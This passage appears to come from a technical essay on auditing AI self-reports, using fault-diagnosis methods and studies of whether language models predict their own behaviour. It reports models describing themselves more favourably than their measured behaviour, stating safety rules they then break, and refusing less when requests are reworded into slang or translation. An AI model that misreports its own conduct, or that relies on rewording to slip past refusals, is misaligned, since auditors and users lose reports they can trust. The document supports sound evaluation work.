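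Suppose instead that the chat question suggested "no" and the form's question suggested "yes". A reporter that repeats the user's view would have given the two observed answers. {R} goes back up to 0.63, and the auditor's obvious next test is to ask again in the chat with the opposite suggestion. Identifying this failure mode also helps the bank choose a repair, which knowing only that "the reporter is broken" would not. The bank could make the wording neutral at once and later train the reporter to resist suggestions.

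The "unknown" mode is essential. It makes no predictions, so no evidence can rule it out. Early diagnostic programs were built on the assumption that their lists of failures were complete, and when an unforeseen failure occurred, they took useless measurements or stopped without a diagnosis. If the bank's engineers listed a blank field as the form's only known failure, a small "unknown" probability would still keep {I2} as a possible explanation. The size of that probability matters, though, because {R} depends entirely on it in the first version of the example.

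Modes also make the search harder. With n components and k modes each, there are kⁿ possible assignments, compared with 2ⁿ when a component either works or does not. Minimal diagnoses also become much less useful, because adding a fault to a successful explanation may now make it fail. Sherlock therefore concentrates on the leading diagnoses, usually about five, and ignores any less than a hundredth as probable as the best. An auditor who listed dozens of ways for a language model to misreport might need a similar limit.

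### The probability of a fault and the degree of blame

A probability of 0.81 for {R} means that {R} is 81% likely to be the correct explanation, not that the reporter bears 81% of the blame. Even a component that is certainly faulty may have made little difference to the outcome, because something else would have produced it anyway.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the *degree of responsibility* of a cause for an outcome as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. Anything that is not a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before a single vote could decide the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each of the six voters in the majority could have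 changed the result alone, so each has responsibility 1. The responsibilities add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second, so they are not shares of a whole. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) likewise warns that degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all", even though it lies between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose the bank's policy did use the postcode, the reporter falsely denied it, and the chat interface was stuck at "no". Repairing only the reporter or only the interface would leave the chat window showing "no". Repairing either one would change the answer only if the other had also been repaired, so k = 1 and each fault has responsibility 1/2 for the false denial. An auditor who had inspected both parts would still give each a probability of 1 of being faulty.

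When only one fault could have produced the outcome, diagnosis and responsibility identify the same part. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (Bertossi, 2023) analyzes a two-gate circuit in which a fault in the second gate is the only minimal diagnosis. That gate has a responsibility of 1, and the other has a responsibility of 0.

Calculating responsibility requires knowing all the facts. Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as expected responsibility, which is the sum of the responsibility in each possible situation multiplied by that situation's probability. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and the marksmen don't know which. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. If each rifle was equally likely to have the live bullet, each marksman's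 degree of blame is 1/10.

In a less symmetrical example, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and considers four situations equally likely. The bottle may already be broken (her responsibility would be 0), her rock and Billy's may hit it together (1/2), hers may hit first (1), or Billy may not have thrown at all (1). Her degree of blame is the average of these values, (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4, or 5/8.

With the auditor's probabilities for the three diagnoses, the reporter's expected responsibility for the contradiction is 0.81 and the form's is 0.17. In the diagnosis {P, I1}, the policy and the chat interface are both faulty. If the interface is stuck at "no", repairing either one would remove the contradiction, so each has an expected responsibility of 0.02. These figures would change for a different outcome. For a refusal due to the postcode, only the policy is a cause, so the reporter's responsibility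 is 0, however badly it described the decision.

Degrees of blame also depend on whose probabilities are used. Chockler and Halpern's definition uses what the agent believed before acting, but they note that legal theorists have also considered what the agent should have believed and what it believed afterwards. If a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for the patient, the degree of blame is 0 by the doctor's own beliefs but high by the beliefs that a proper check would have produced. The auditor arrived at 0.81 after the event, so it does not measure how far the bank was to blame for putting the reporter into service.

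## Can statistics over many runs find the faulty part?

Minimal diagnosis gets no information from successful runs, and it ranks its candidates using probabilities that depend on fault rates the auditor had to make up. Spectrum-based fault localization uses both successful and failed runs. It doesn't require fault rates or a description of each part, but it does require many runs and a way to tell whether each one passed or failed.

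### Spectra and suspiciousness scores

A *spectrum* is a table with a row for each run and a column for each part. An entry is 1 if the part was involved in the run and 0 otherwise, and an extra column shows which runs failed. The more closely a part's column resembles the failure column, the more suspect the part is. A *suspiciousness score* measures this resemblance.

For a given part, let f be the number of failed runs that used it and s the number of successful runs that used it. Let F and S be the total numbers of failed and successful runs. Two well-known scores are

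Tarantula = (f/F) / (f/F + s/S)

Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + s)).

A part's Tarantula score is 1 if it appears only in failed runs and 0.5 if it is equally common in failed and successful runs. Its Ochiai score is 1 only if it appears in every failed run and no successful run.

Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2007), in *On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization*, illustrate the scores with a small program that should sort fractions. A bug makes it swap the numerators of two fractions but not their denominators. One of six test inputs gives a wrong result. The block of code with the bug gets the highest score on both measures, 0.71 on Tarantula and 0.58 on Ochiai. On another input, the bug corrupts the fractions halfway through, but later swaps happen to undo the damage, so the run counts as a success. Hidden errors like this lower the faulty part's score. They could also occur in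 self-reports, for instance if a broken display turned a false denial into a true statement.

The same study compared nine scores on 120 versions of seven small programs, each version with a single planted fault. Ochiai did best, and a programmer who followed its ranking would find the fault after checking about 20% of the code on average. About six failed runs were enough for the best accuracy. Adding successful runs, up to 20, sometimes improved the ranking and sometimes made it worse.

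### An invented audit of eight runs

Suppose the bank has two checkpoints (saved versions) of its policy, P1 and P2; two reporters, R1 and R2; and two interfaces, the chat window (I1) and the web form (I2). Both checkpoints come from the same base weights, B, and each reporter is an adapter that attaches to them, so every run uses B.

In each run, the auditor asks whether the postcode affected a decision and compares the displayed answer with the result of a paired test. The run fails if they disagree. The reporter, the interface or the policy could cause a failure. The policy might do so by treating postcodes erratically, so that their effect in the test differs from their effect in the reported decision. The auditor tries all eight combinations of these three parts.

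| Policy | Reporter | Interface | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | R1 | I1 | Failed |
| P2 | R1 | I1 | Failed |
| P1 | R1 | I2 | Failed |
| P2 | R1 | I2 | Passed |
| P1 | R2 | I1 | Passed |
| P2 | R2 | I1 | Passed |
| P1 | R2 | I2 | Passed |
| P2 | R2 | I2 | Passed |

R1 took part in all three failures and one success, so its Ochiai score is 3/√(3 × 4), or 0.87. The same formula gives the other scores.

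| Part | Failed runs | Successful runs | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| P1 | 2 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| I1 | 2 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P2 | 1 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| I2 | 1 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| R2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank R1 first, but Ochiai ranks the base weights (B) second, while Tarantula ranks them below P1 and I1. Tarantula's ranking depends only on each part's ratio of successful to failed runs. Ochiai also lowers P1's score because one of the failures happened without P1.

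In either case, B's Ochiai score depends only on the overall failure rate, so it is not evidence about whether the base weights are faulty. A part used in every run has f = F and s = S, so its Ochiai score is F/√(F × (F + S)). This simplifies to √(F/(F + S)), the square root of the failure rate, which is √(3/8) = 0.61 here. If 90% of the runs had failed, B would have scored 0.95. On Tarantula, a part used in every run always scores 0.5.

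#### Why the auditor has to swap parts

If the auditor had used P1, R1 and I1 in every run, all the columns would be identical and all the parts would get the same score, no matter how many runs there were. The same problem remains for any parts that are never swapped or are always swapped together. For example, if R1 always came with the chat window and R2 with the form, the auditor could not tell R1 and I1 apart. With a product like Grok, outsiders can usually vary only the interface.

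Ordinary software has this weakness too. In *SEMLOC*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a function that adds a number instead of subtracting it. The result is right for small inputs and wrong for large ones, but every test runs the same lines, so the lines all get the same score. They found that in 185 of 809 real bugs in Python programs, the faulty line tied with at least half of the lines the tests ran. Ochiai ranked the faulty line first in only 2.2% of those 185 cases.

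The proposed remedy is to change what the spectrum records. A language model writes checks on the values at particular points in the program, and the spectrum records which checks each test violates. In the 185 difficult cases, these violations alone put the faulty line first 40.9% of the time. An auditor of self-reports could likewise record whether the raw answer agreed with the paired test and whether the display agreed with the raw answer. These columns would be useful even when every run involves the same parts.

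A high score can still point to a symptom. In the subtraction example, a check on the function's final output matched the failures perfectly and scored 1, while the check next to the bug scored 0.71 because successful tests violated it as well. To identify the bug, Yang and colleagues had the model patch each suspect line and then reran the tests. For the bank, a check on the final display would also match the failures perfectly, because that is where the auditor looks for them.

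### Combining spectra with hitting sets

Suspiciousness scores rate each part separately, which can place a healthy part above the faulty ones when there are two faults. Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2009), in *Spectrum-based Multiple Fault Localization*, give an example with three functions, of which the first two are faulty. Among the five test runs, one failing run uses only the first function and another uses only the second, so both must be faulty. Yet their Ochiai scores are each 0.6, while the healthy third function scores 0.7 because it took part in two failures and no successes.

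Their program, Barinel, avoids this by treating the parts used in each failed run as a conflict set, then finding sets of parts that include at least one part from every conflict set. The bank's three failures give the conflict sets {P1, R1, I1, B}, {P2, R1, I1, B} and {P1, R1, I2, B}. The minimal hitting sets are {R1}, {B}, {P1, I1}, {P1, P2} and {I1, I2}.

Barinel then uses the successes to rank these candidates. It allows for intermittent faults, which spoil some runs and not others, by giving each suspected part j a probability hⱼ of working correctly in a run. A run succeeds only if every suspected part that it uses works correctly, so

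P(success) = ∏ hⱼ for the suspected parts in the run

P(failure) = 1 − P(success).

Multiplying these probabilities over all the runs gives the likelihood of the results under a candidate. Barinel picks the values of h that maximize this likelihood.

The four runs with R1 include three failures and one success. If only R1 is faulty, these runs contribute a factor of h(1 − h)³, which has a maximum of 0.105 at h = 1/4. The four runs without R1 all succeeded, as they should if nothing else is faulty, so they contribute a factor of 1.

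If P1 and I1 are both faulty, with probabilities a and b of working correctly, the likelihood is

(1 − ab)(1 − a)(1 − b)a²b².

The first factor comes from the failed run that used both parts, and the next two come from the failed runs that used only one of them. The last two factors, a² and b², come from the three successful runs that used at least one of the parts. The product reaches its maximum of 0.013 when a and b are both about 0.59.

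The likelihoods still have to be combined with a prior for each candidate. Barinel gives every part the same prior fault probability, and the last column of the table uses 0.10.

| Candidate | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| {R1} | 0.105 | 93% |
| {B} | 0.0050 | 4.4% |
| {P1, I1} | 0.013 | 1.3% |
| {P1, P2} | 0.0066 | 0.6% |
| {I1, I2} | 0.0066 | 0.6% |

The base weights (B) have the lowest likelihood because they took part in five successes. They still rank second because a single fault has a higher prior probability than a double fault. B would be as probable as R1 only if its prior odds of being faulty were about 21 times R1's.

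For programs with a single fault, Abreu and colleagues proved that Barinel's ranking is the best possible given the spectrum. They also showed that scores such as Ochiai and Tarantula give the same ranking once the programmer drops every part that was absent from a failed run. In the bank's case, only R1 and B remain, ranked in that order.

In a test on 128 single-fault versions of small programs, Barinel found 60% of the faults within the first 10% of the code inspected, compared with 52% for Ochiai and 46% for Tarantula. When programs had up to five faults, it usually wasted less of the programmer's effort than the other methods. All of these programs were conventional software with planted faults, and Barinel seems never to have been tested this way on self-reports.

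#### How firm is the result?

With only eight runs, one mistake in the auditor's scoring could replace a clear answer with four explanations of similar probability, so each combination needs many repeats. Suppose the run with P1, R2 and I1 had also been scored as a failure. P1, R1 and I1 would then each have appeared in three failures and one success, and all three would have an Ochiai score of 0.75. R1 alone could no longer explain every failure. With the same prior of 0.10, Barinel would give about 21% to each of the pairs {P1, R1}, {P1, I1} and {R1, I1}, and 18% to the base weights.

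More repeats would not fix a wrong assumption. Barinel assumes that parts fail independently and that a faulty part has the same chance of working whatever it is combined with. The base weights might instead have a defect that shows up only when adapter R1 is attached. The failures would then follow R1 just as closely, and a model that allowed for this interaction would also give a likelihood of 0.105. Replacing R1 would still remove the failures, so the bank might not care about the difference unless it later trained a third reporter on the same base weights and the defect came back.

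### A test on teams of language-model agents

The closest application to language models is in multi-agent systems, where several agents built on these models divide up a task. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) presented FAMAS in *Who is Introducing the Failure?* as a method for finding the agent and the action responsible for a failed task.

They tested it on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failure logs. Of these, 126 come from systems that an algorithm assembled and 58 from Magentic-One, which people designed by hand. Three experts agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive error for each log. In one case, the system had to find a figure in a student paper about feeding a dragon. An agent ran a poorly worded web search early on, repeated the mistake later, and never recovered. A language model that read the log attributed the failure to a different step, where the words "file not found"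 appeared.

FAMAS first runs the failed task another 20 times. A language model then converts each log into a sequence of triples (which agent acted, what it did and what state resulted) and groups triples that mean the same thing. These triples are the columns of the spectrum. FAMAS scores each triple with a standard formula called Kulczynski2, which averages the share of failed runs that contain the triple with the share of the triple's runs that failed. It then adjusts the score for how often the action recurs within a run and how typical the action is of that agent.

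An answer counted as correct only if the right triple ranked first with no ties. FAMAS named the right agent in 106 of the 184 logs (57.6%) and the right action in 54 (29.3%). Ge and colleagues compared FAMAS with twelve other methods: random choice, six ways of prompting GPT-4o, and five versions of FAMAS that used standard scores. The table includes the best prompts at each level.

| Method | Agent correct | Action correct |
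|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 51.9% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log, given the task's answer | 54.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o, step by step, given the task's answer | 35.0% | 19.7% |
| Spectrum with Ochiai | 54.3% | 21.7% |
| Spectrum with Kulczynski2 | 54.3% | 21.2% |
| Spectrum with Jaccard or DStar | 53.3% | 20.7% |
| Spectrum with Tarantula | 2.7% | 2.2% |
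| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.3% |

GPT-4o did no better than chance at naming the faulty action unless it had the correct answer to the task. FAMAS also needs some way to tell whether each replay succeeded, so the prompts that included the answer are the fairer comparison. FAMAS has a small lead over those prompts at naming the faulty agent and a larger one at naming the faulty action. On the 126 shorter logs, step-by-step prompting with the answer named slightly more actions correctly than FAMAS did (25.5% against 23.8%). Most of FAMAS's advantage came from the Magentic-One logs, where it named 41.4% of the actions correctly and no prompt reached 9%.

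Ge and colleagues attribute the Tarantula version's sharp drop in accuracy to its reliance on successful runs. If every replay fails, S is zero and the score becomes meaningless. Ties probably contributed too. Tarantula gives a score of exactly 1 to any action that appears only in failed runs, however rare, and a tie for first place counted as a wrong answer.

When every replay fails, Ochiai still ranks the actions, but only by how common they are, because the formula reduces to the square root of the share of runs that contain the action. A harmless planning step that opens every run would come first. An auditor whose system gives a wrong report every time would have the same problem and would need to find a combination of parts that sometimes gives a correct one.

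FAMAS is slow, taking an average of 105 minutes per log (38 for the algorithm-built systems and 248 for Magentic-One). Nearly all of that time goes to replaying tasks and processing the logs, so fewer replays would save much of it. With five replays instead of 20, FAMAS still named an average of 99.6 agents and 46 actions correctly. The action result may also be somewhat inflated, because one setting in the formula is near its best value on these same 184 logs, and other values gave as few as 46 correct actions.

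Even when FAMAS is correct, it identifies an agent or an action, not a part of a network. Two agents may run on the same model with different instructions, so blaming one does not show whether the fault lies in its instructions or in the weights. The method could help if the bank's reporter were a separate agent with its own log, but it would not distinguish a fault in the policy from a fault in the reporter inside a single network.

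#### Later work on the same benchmark

GPT-4o is an old model, so the table shows little about how well current models would do by just reading the logs. Newer methods also go beyond simple prompting. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) used the same 184 logs to test a method that works out how the steps depend on each other. The comparison included two models trained specifically to attribute failures, one of them on replays with altered steps.

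Newer benchmarks are far larger. Who&When Pro, as *ReCast* (2026) describes it, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers injected one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This makes the labels more certain than an expert's judgement after the fact, but the faults are artificial. *BLADE* (2026) tests another attribution method on both natural and injected failures, and had to remove details that revealed where the errors had been injected.

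Expert labels have a different weakness, according to *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), because experts can reasonably blame different steps for the same failure. The paper criticises existing benchmarks for treating attribution as a rigid labelling task. It proposes a benchmark that keeps several perspectives and also assesses the reasoning behind an attribution. If this is right, some of the 130 actions that FAMAS got "wrong" may have been defensible answers.

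### Scores for individual neurons

Since a neural network does not run different lines of code for different inputs, researchers have tried using its neurons as the parts. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) counted a neuron as taking part in a run if its activation exceeded a chosen threshold, then computed Tarantula, Ochiai and DStar scores from the network's correct and incorrect classifications. The networks were tiny by current standards, with 150 to 512 hidden neurons, and classified handwritten digits or small photographs.

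Eniser and colleagues had no known faulty neuron to find, so they tested the rankings indirectly. They took images that a network had classified correctly and altered them slightly to excite the most suspicious neurons. In one digit network, exciting the top ten cut accuracy to 20–23%, depending on which score ranked the neurons, while exciting ten random neurons cut it only to 75%. On the photograph networks, the Tarantula and Ochiai scores beat random choice overall, but DStar did not.

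Eniser and colleagues' experiment shows that the suspicious neurons strongly influence the output, but it doesn't show that they were poorly trained, as the paper concludes. A healthy neuron could also cause errors if someone altered an image to push the neuron's activity far beyond its usual range. The threshold is also a problem, because changing it changes which neurons count as active and therefore the whole spectrum.

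Later studies had mixed results, again mostly on networks that are not language models. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that the Ochiai and Barinel formulas often picked the same neurons, while Tarantula picked a different set, especially in networks for images. *QNNRepair* (2023) used seven different scores to choose neurons to repair and compared them with random choice. In one network, choosing by score led to accuracy more than 20% higher than choosing at random. In larger networks the advantage was smaller, and random choice was occasionally slightly better.

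*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) reports a clearer benefit. Repairing the neurons it ranked highest worked much better than repairing random or low-ranked ones. However, it ranks neurons by Shapley values rather than a spectrum. Shapley values estimate how much each neuron contributes to the unwanted behaviour in combination with others. The result therefore supports locating a fault before repairing it more strongly than it supports DeepFault's method of locating it.

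Other tools look for mistakes in how developers set up and trained a network, such as a wrong learning rate. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, tested four of them on 22 faulty models. The best tool found 31% of the known faults on average. One tool recommended a particular function for the last layer in 20 of the 22 cases, although in 73% of those cases the network already used it.

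Humbatova and colleagues searched for other repairs that worked at least as well as the known one and found dozens per model on average. When they accepted these repairs too, the best result rose to 61%. The known "fault" was therefore only one of many places where a developer could have fixed the model. Similarly, if a bank could stop the contradictions with either a neutral question or a retrained reporter, a ranking that included only one of them would not be wrong.

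### From planted faults to real ones

Most of these evaluations used planted faults, because the researchers then know where the fault is. In *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017) checked whether the methods that did best on planted faults also did best on real ones. They repeated ten published comparisons between methods on 2,995 planted faults and 310 real faults in the same Java programs.

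Seven of the ten comparisons held up on the artificial faults, though the differences were small. On the real faults, four were reversed and the other six showed no significant difference. Metallaxis, a method that makes small changes to a program and checks which tests are affected, had the best average result of seven methods on artificial faults but the second worst on real faults.

The spectrum-based methods still worked on real faults. With Ochiai, the programmer would find the first faulty statement about 4% of the way down the ranking on average, slightly sooner than for artificial faults. The choice of formula explained no more than 2% of the variation that was not due to the particular bug, so the bank's auditor has more to gain from a better set of runs than from a long search for the best formula.

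Real faults also differ in form from artificial ones. The artificial faults were small changes to single statements, whereas Pearson and colleagues cite figures showing that 76% of real repairs touch several statements and 30% consist of adding missing code. Tests of self-reports could have a similar mismatch. A researcher could easily plant a fault by training one adapter to deny every effect of a postcode, and a spectrum would probably find it. But a real reporter and its replacement might both have learned nothing about how the policy uses postcodes. The same runs would then fail whichever one was used, and the high scores would go to other parts that happened to vary with the failures.

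## Can observed behaviour show whether the policy or the report is wrong?

The audit of eight runs used a paired test to decide whether each displayed answer was true. An auditor can check conflicting reports in the same way, by measuring the behaviour they describe. This can show whether the reporter or the interface is faulty, but not whether the policy meets its specification.

### Two reports and one measurement

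Suppose the bank's model reports in one conversation that changing the postcode would alter 0 in 100 of its decisions, and in another that it would alter 20 in 100. The auditor runs the paired test on 100 applications and counts the decisions that change. For simplicity, assume the policy always gives identical applications the same decision.

| Decisions that change | Reports | Policy |
|---|---|---|
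| 0 | The first fits and the second is too high | No breach in this sample |
| 20 | The second fits and the first is too low | Breaks the bank's rule |
| 60 | Neither fits | Breaks the bank's rule |

If 20 decisions change, there are two faults. The policy uses postcodes, and either the reporter or an interface produced a false denial.

A report may match by luck. With 20 changes among 100 applications, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from 13% to 29%, so a report of 15 or 25 would have fitted too. Finding no changes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. To find out whether a reporter tracks the policy, the auditor needs many predictions about different situations.

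When neither report matches the observed behaviour, the reporter may have been wrong both times, but the auditor should first check that the test and the reports concern the same thing. For instance, the reports may describe current applicants while the test used old files.

Both reports can be true if the behaviour varies by context. Say half of the 100 applicants are self-employed and all 20 changes are among them. "0 in 100" is then right about salaried applicants, and "20 in 100" is right about the whole sample. If only a tenth of the bank's real applicants are self-employed, the rate in daily use would be 4%, which fits neither report. The auditor should therefore ask about and test each group separately. The policy still breaks the bank's rule, but only for the self-employed.

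General self-descriptions are harder to check. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 scenarios, each with two opposed courses of action, and asked 25 models for advice. Models often agreed that people should think before acting, then recommended the impulsive option. One such recommendation is weak evidence of a contradiction, since a person who generally favours caution may still advise speed in a particular dilemma. The prompt also required the models to choose one option, when they might otherwise have hedged. The stronger evidence is that the models' self-reported values predicted their recommendations poorly across the whole set of scenarios.

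### Can models predict their own behaviour?

Blandfort and Pawar developed their pipeline of eight links to interpret a large experiment on this question. The experiment used nine evaluations, on topics such as sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure and forbidden actions by agents. It tested nine models from six companies, three of them both with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries.

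Each evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy test, each condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject when a user insists on a wrong one. The researchers asked each model to predict how many times out of 100 it would do this, then correlated its predictions with the measured rates across conditions. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour. A model that gave the same number for every condition scored 0.

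| Information given | Whom the question is about | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Exact test items | The model itself | +0.24 |
| Exact test items | AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test items | Other models, each answering about itself | +0.35 |
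| No question asked | Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Taken alone, +0.24 looks like modest self-knowledge. The controls make that reading doubtful.

The first control keeps the test items but asks about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself. A model with private knowledge of itself should do better when asked about itself, but the question about the model did slightly worse, by 0.03 (95% interval from 0.10 worse to 0.03 better). The text around the question still addressed the model as "you", so the model could have answered the general question as if it were about itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote that text in the third person for the six smaller models. On five evaluations, the correlations were then +0.37 for the question about the model and +0.38 for the general one.

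In another control, the researchers averaged the other models' predictions about themselves and compared the average with the target model's behaviour. This gave +0.35, but averaging cancels some of the errors in individual predictions, which gives the other models an advantage. A fairer test scores one model's answers at a time. Those answers scored +0.27 against the answering model's own behaviour and +0.25 against other models' behaviour, so almost nothing in them was specific to the model that gave them.

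Comparing a model's measured behaviour with that of other models shows how much there was for it to know about itself in particular. Models mostly find the same exam subjects hard. Only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam accuracy was specific to one model, so a failure of self-knowledge there means little. In a test of whether an airline's service agent breaks company policy under pressure, about 97% was specific to the model, yet self-prediction reached only +0.01 from a description and +0.11 with the test items. This result also needs caution, because there were only seven test conditions per model and the test items showed just the start of a long conversation, which would be hard to forecast even with good self-knowledge.

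The measured rates also contain chance variation, so even a perfect predictor could not reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest possible correlation in each case and dropped cases where the behaviour was too noisy or hardly varied. With the exact items, the median self-prediction reached 27% of that maximum.

Past records helped the models predict their own behaviour, but not because they recognised themselves in the records. When a model saw its own measured rates on other conditions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at +0.19. When Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the models' behaviour from the same records, the correlation was +0.28. Claude Sonnet 4 might simply be better at reading data, so the researchers also had the six smaller models read one another's records. The correlation was +0.24 when they used their own records and +0.25 when they used the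 others'.

Despite these results, models may still know something about themselves. Predictions from the exact items still had a small correlation with behaviour (+0.12) after the researchers removed what other models' behaviour could predict, though some of that correlation could come from reading the items well. The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models', but the interval was too wide to exclude a modest improvement.

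#### The favourable bias of "I"

The models mostly made more favourable predictions for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, their predictions for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted 7 points more for themselves when they had only a description. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main comparisons.

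An auditor should therefore give little weight to "I would never do that", and can check it by asking what AI agents in general would do. If the answers differ, the general one is often closer to the measured rate, but it can be far too low. On PropensityBench, the test of misuse under pressure, predictions from a description were 42 points too low when models predicted their own behaviour and 35 points too low when they predicted the behaviour of AI agents in general.

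### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

The models gave much the same uninformative answers each time, so unstable answers do not explain these failures. Blandfort and Pawar compared two halves of the repeated predictions and found a reliability between 0.8 and 0.95.

A search for contradictions would miss such a reporter. If it answers "no" 98% of the time, two of its answers will differ 3.9% of the time (2 × 0.98 × 0.02). That figure is the same whether the policy never misbehaves or does so half the time, because it depends only on the reporter.

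*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used a different method and also found that self-reports were consistent but poorly predicted behaviour. Each of the 25 models answered 300 questionnaire items about tendencies such as caution and wordiness, and repeated the questionnaire until it had 30 sets of answers. The scores were almost identical across runs, with correlations of at least 0.965. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary answers. On average, the self-reports correlated with these ratings at 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18).

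Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though with only 25 models the interval included zero. For caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while human raters judged it slightly more guarded than average.

The questionnaire also had two formats, direct statements and short scenarios. Both were meant to measure the same tendencies, but their rankings of the models were almost uncorrelated (−0.07 on average). Thirty repetitions of one format would have missed this conflict. An auditor looking for contradictions should vary the questions as well as repeat them, although a reporter could still be wrong in every format.

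Who measures the behaviour also matters. For responsiveness (roughly, how far a model adapts to the user and engages), self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at only 0.18 with human ratings. The language models may share an idea of a good assistant with the models they rate. If so, an automated audit could confirm a report that people would reject. The result is tentative because the difference between the two correlations only just reached statistical significance and Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons.

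Reports can also change while behaviour stays the same. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes experiments with steering, which alters a model's internal activations in a chosen direction. Steering along directions for risk-taking or broad personality traits changed self-reports more than a control did in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and task, but never changed behaviour more than the control did. Steering along directions derived from the model's own choices changed behaviour but had only weak effects on self-reports. A developer who corrects a model's self-description therefore needs to measure the behaviour again to know whether it changed. An unchanged self-description is also not evidence that the policy has stayed the same.

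### Comparing stated safety rules with refusals

The Symbolic-Neural Consistency Audit, a method from April 2026, looks for false reports directly by testing models against their own safety rules. For each of 45 categories of possibly harmful request, the audit asks a model whether it refuses by default, what exceptions it makes and whether the wording of a request matters.

Another language model then classifies the answer, and the audit records it as a *typed predicate*, a formal condition whose type determines what breaks it. An absolute rule requires the model to refuse every request in the category, so one case of compliance breaks it. A conditional rule allows stated exceptions. An adaptive rule also depends on how the user frames the request. If the answer is too vague, or the model won't describe its rule, the audit labels the rule opaque. The audit then sends the model test requests,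 classifies each response as a refusal or compliance, and compares it with the rule.

The audit covered 47,496 observations of four models. On the 32 categories where all four had stated a usable rule, the consistency scores were 0.80 for o4-mini, 0.57 for GPT-4.1, 0.30 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.25 for a Llama model, where 1 means full agreement between rule and behaviour. The score for o4-mini leaves out the other 13 categories, for which it gave no usable rule. On hate speech, for example, it answered only that it couldn't share that. Penalising such answers lowered its score to 0.57, close to GPT-4.1's.

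Many of the failures involved models that had claimed to refuse without exception. Refusals also depended heavily on wording. GPT-4.1's refusal rate fell from 67% to 23% when the requests were put into slang, misspelled, translated or otherwise altered.

A mismatch still does not show whether the rule or the behaviour is wrong. DeepSeek-V3.1 said it would refuse all requests for religious proselytising, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. It broke this rule in all ten tests. Most people would probably see nothing wrong with the post, so the report is more likely to be wrong than the policy. It claimed a prohibition that the policy didn't have and arguably didn't need. If a model had promised never to help someone hunt down a person and then did so, the policy would be at fault. The audit would record both cases as the same kind of violation.

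The interface could distort the results as well. When the audit sent o4-mini a question about hunting down a human, the cloud provider's filter blocked it before the model could answer, and the audit counted this as a refusal. That is reasonable for judging the whole product, but the block is not evidence about the model's policy. The questions about the rules may also have encouraged absolute answers, because the model was asked for precise criteria and warned that its responses would be tested.

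### Separating the motives behind an action

Reports about reasons are harder to check, because the auditor can observe an action but not the motive. In *Why Did My Model Do That?* (2026), Aditya and Gerson changed one part of a scenario at a time to see which of a model's stated motives affected what it did.

In one scenario, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used its product to monitor ethnic minorities in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email. When the researchers required it to justify its edits, its notes mentioned protecting investors in 100% of the runs with a warning, legal compliance in 97% and ethical concerns in 84%. Since most of these notes mentioned all three motives, they could not show which one mattered most.

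| Change to the scenario | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The legal review contains nothing worrying | 0% |
| The ethical content is removed | 35% |
| The prompt no longer mentions an automated workflow | 51% |
| The review denies any risk to investors | 54% |
| A legal assessment is added | 56% |
| Disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| Several major factors are removed together | About 3% |

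Removing the ethical content had a larger effect than removing any other single motive, although ethics appeared in the notes less often than investors or the law. When the researchers changed only the recipient of the email, the model gave a warning in 88% of emails to the board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Whether the recipient had a financial stake evidently mattered too, so the model was not simply objecting to surveillance wherever it could.

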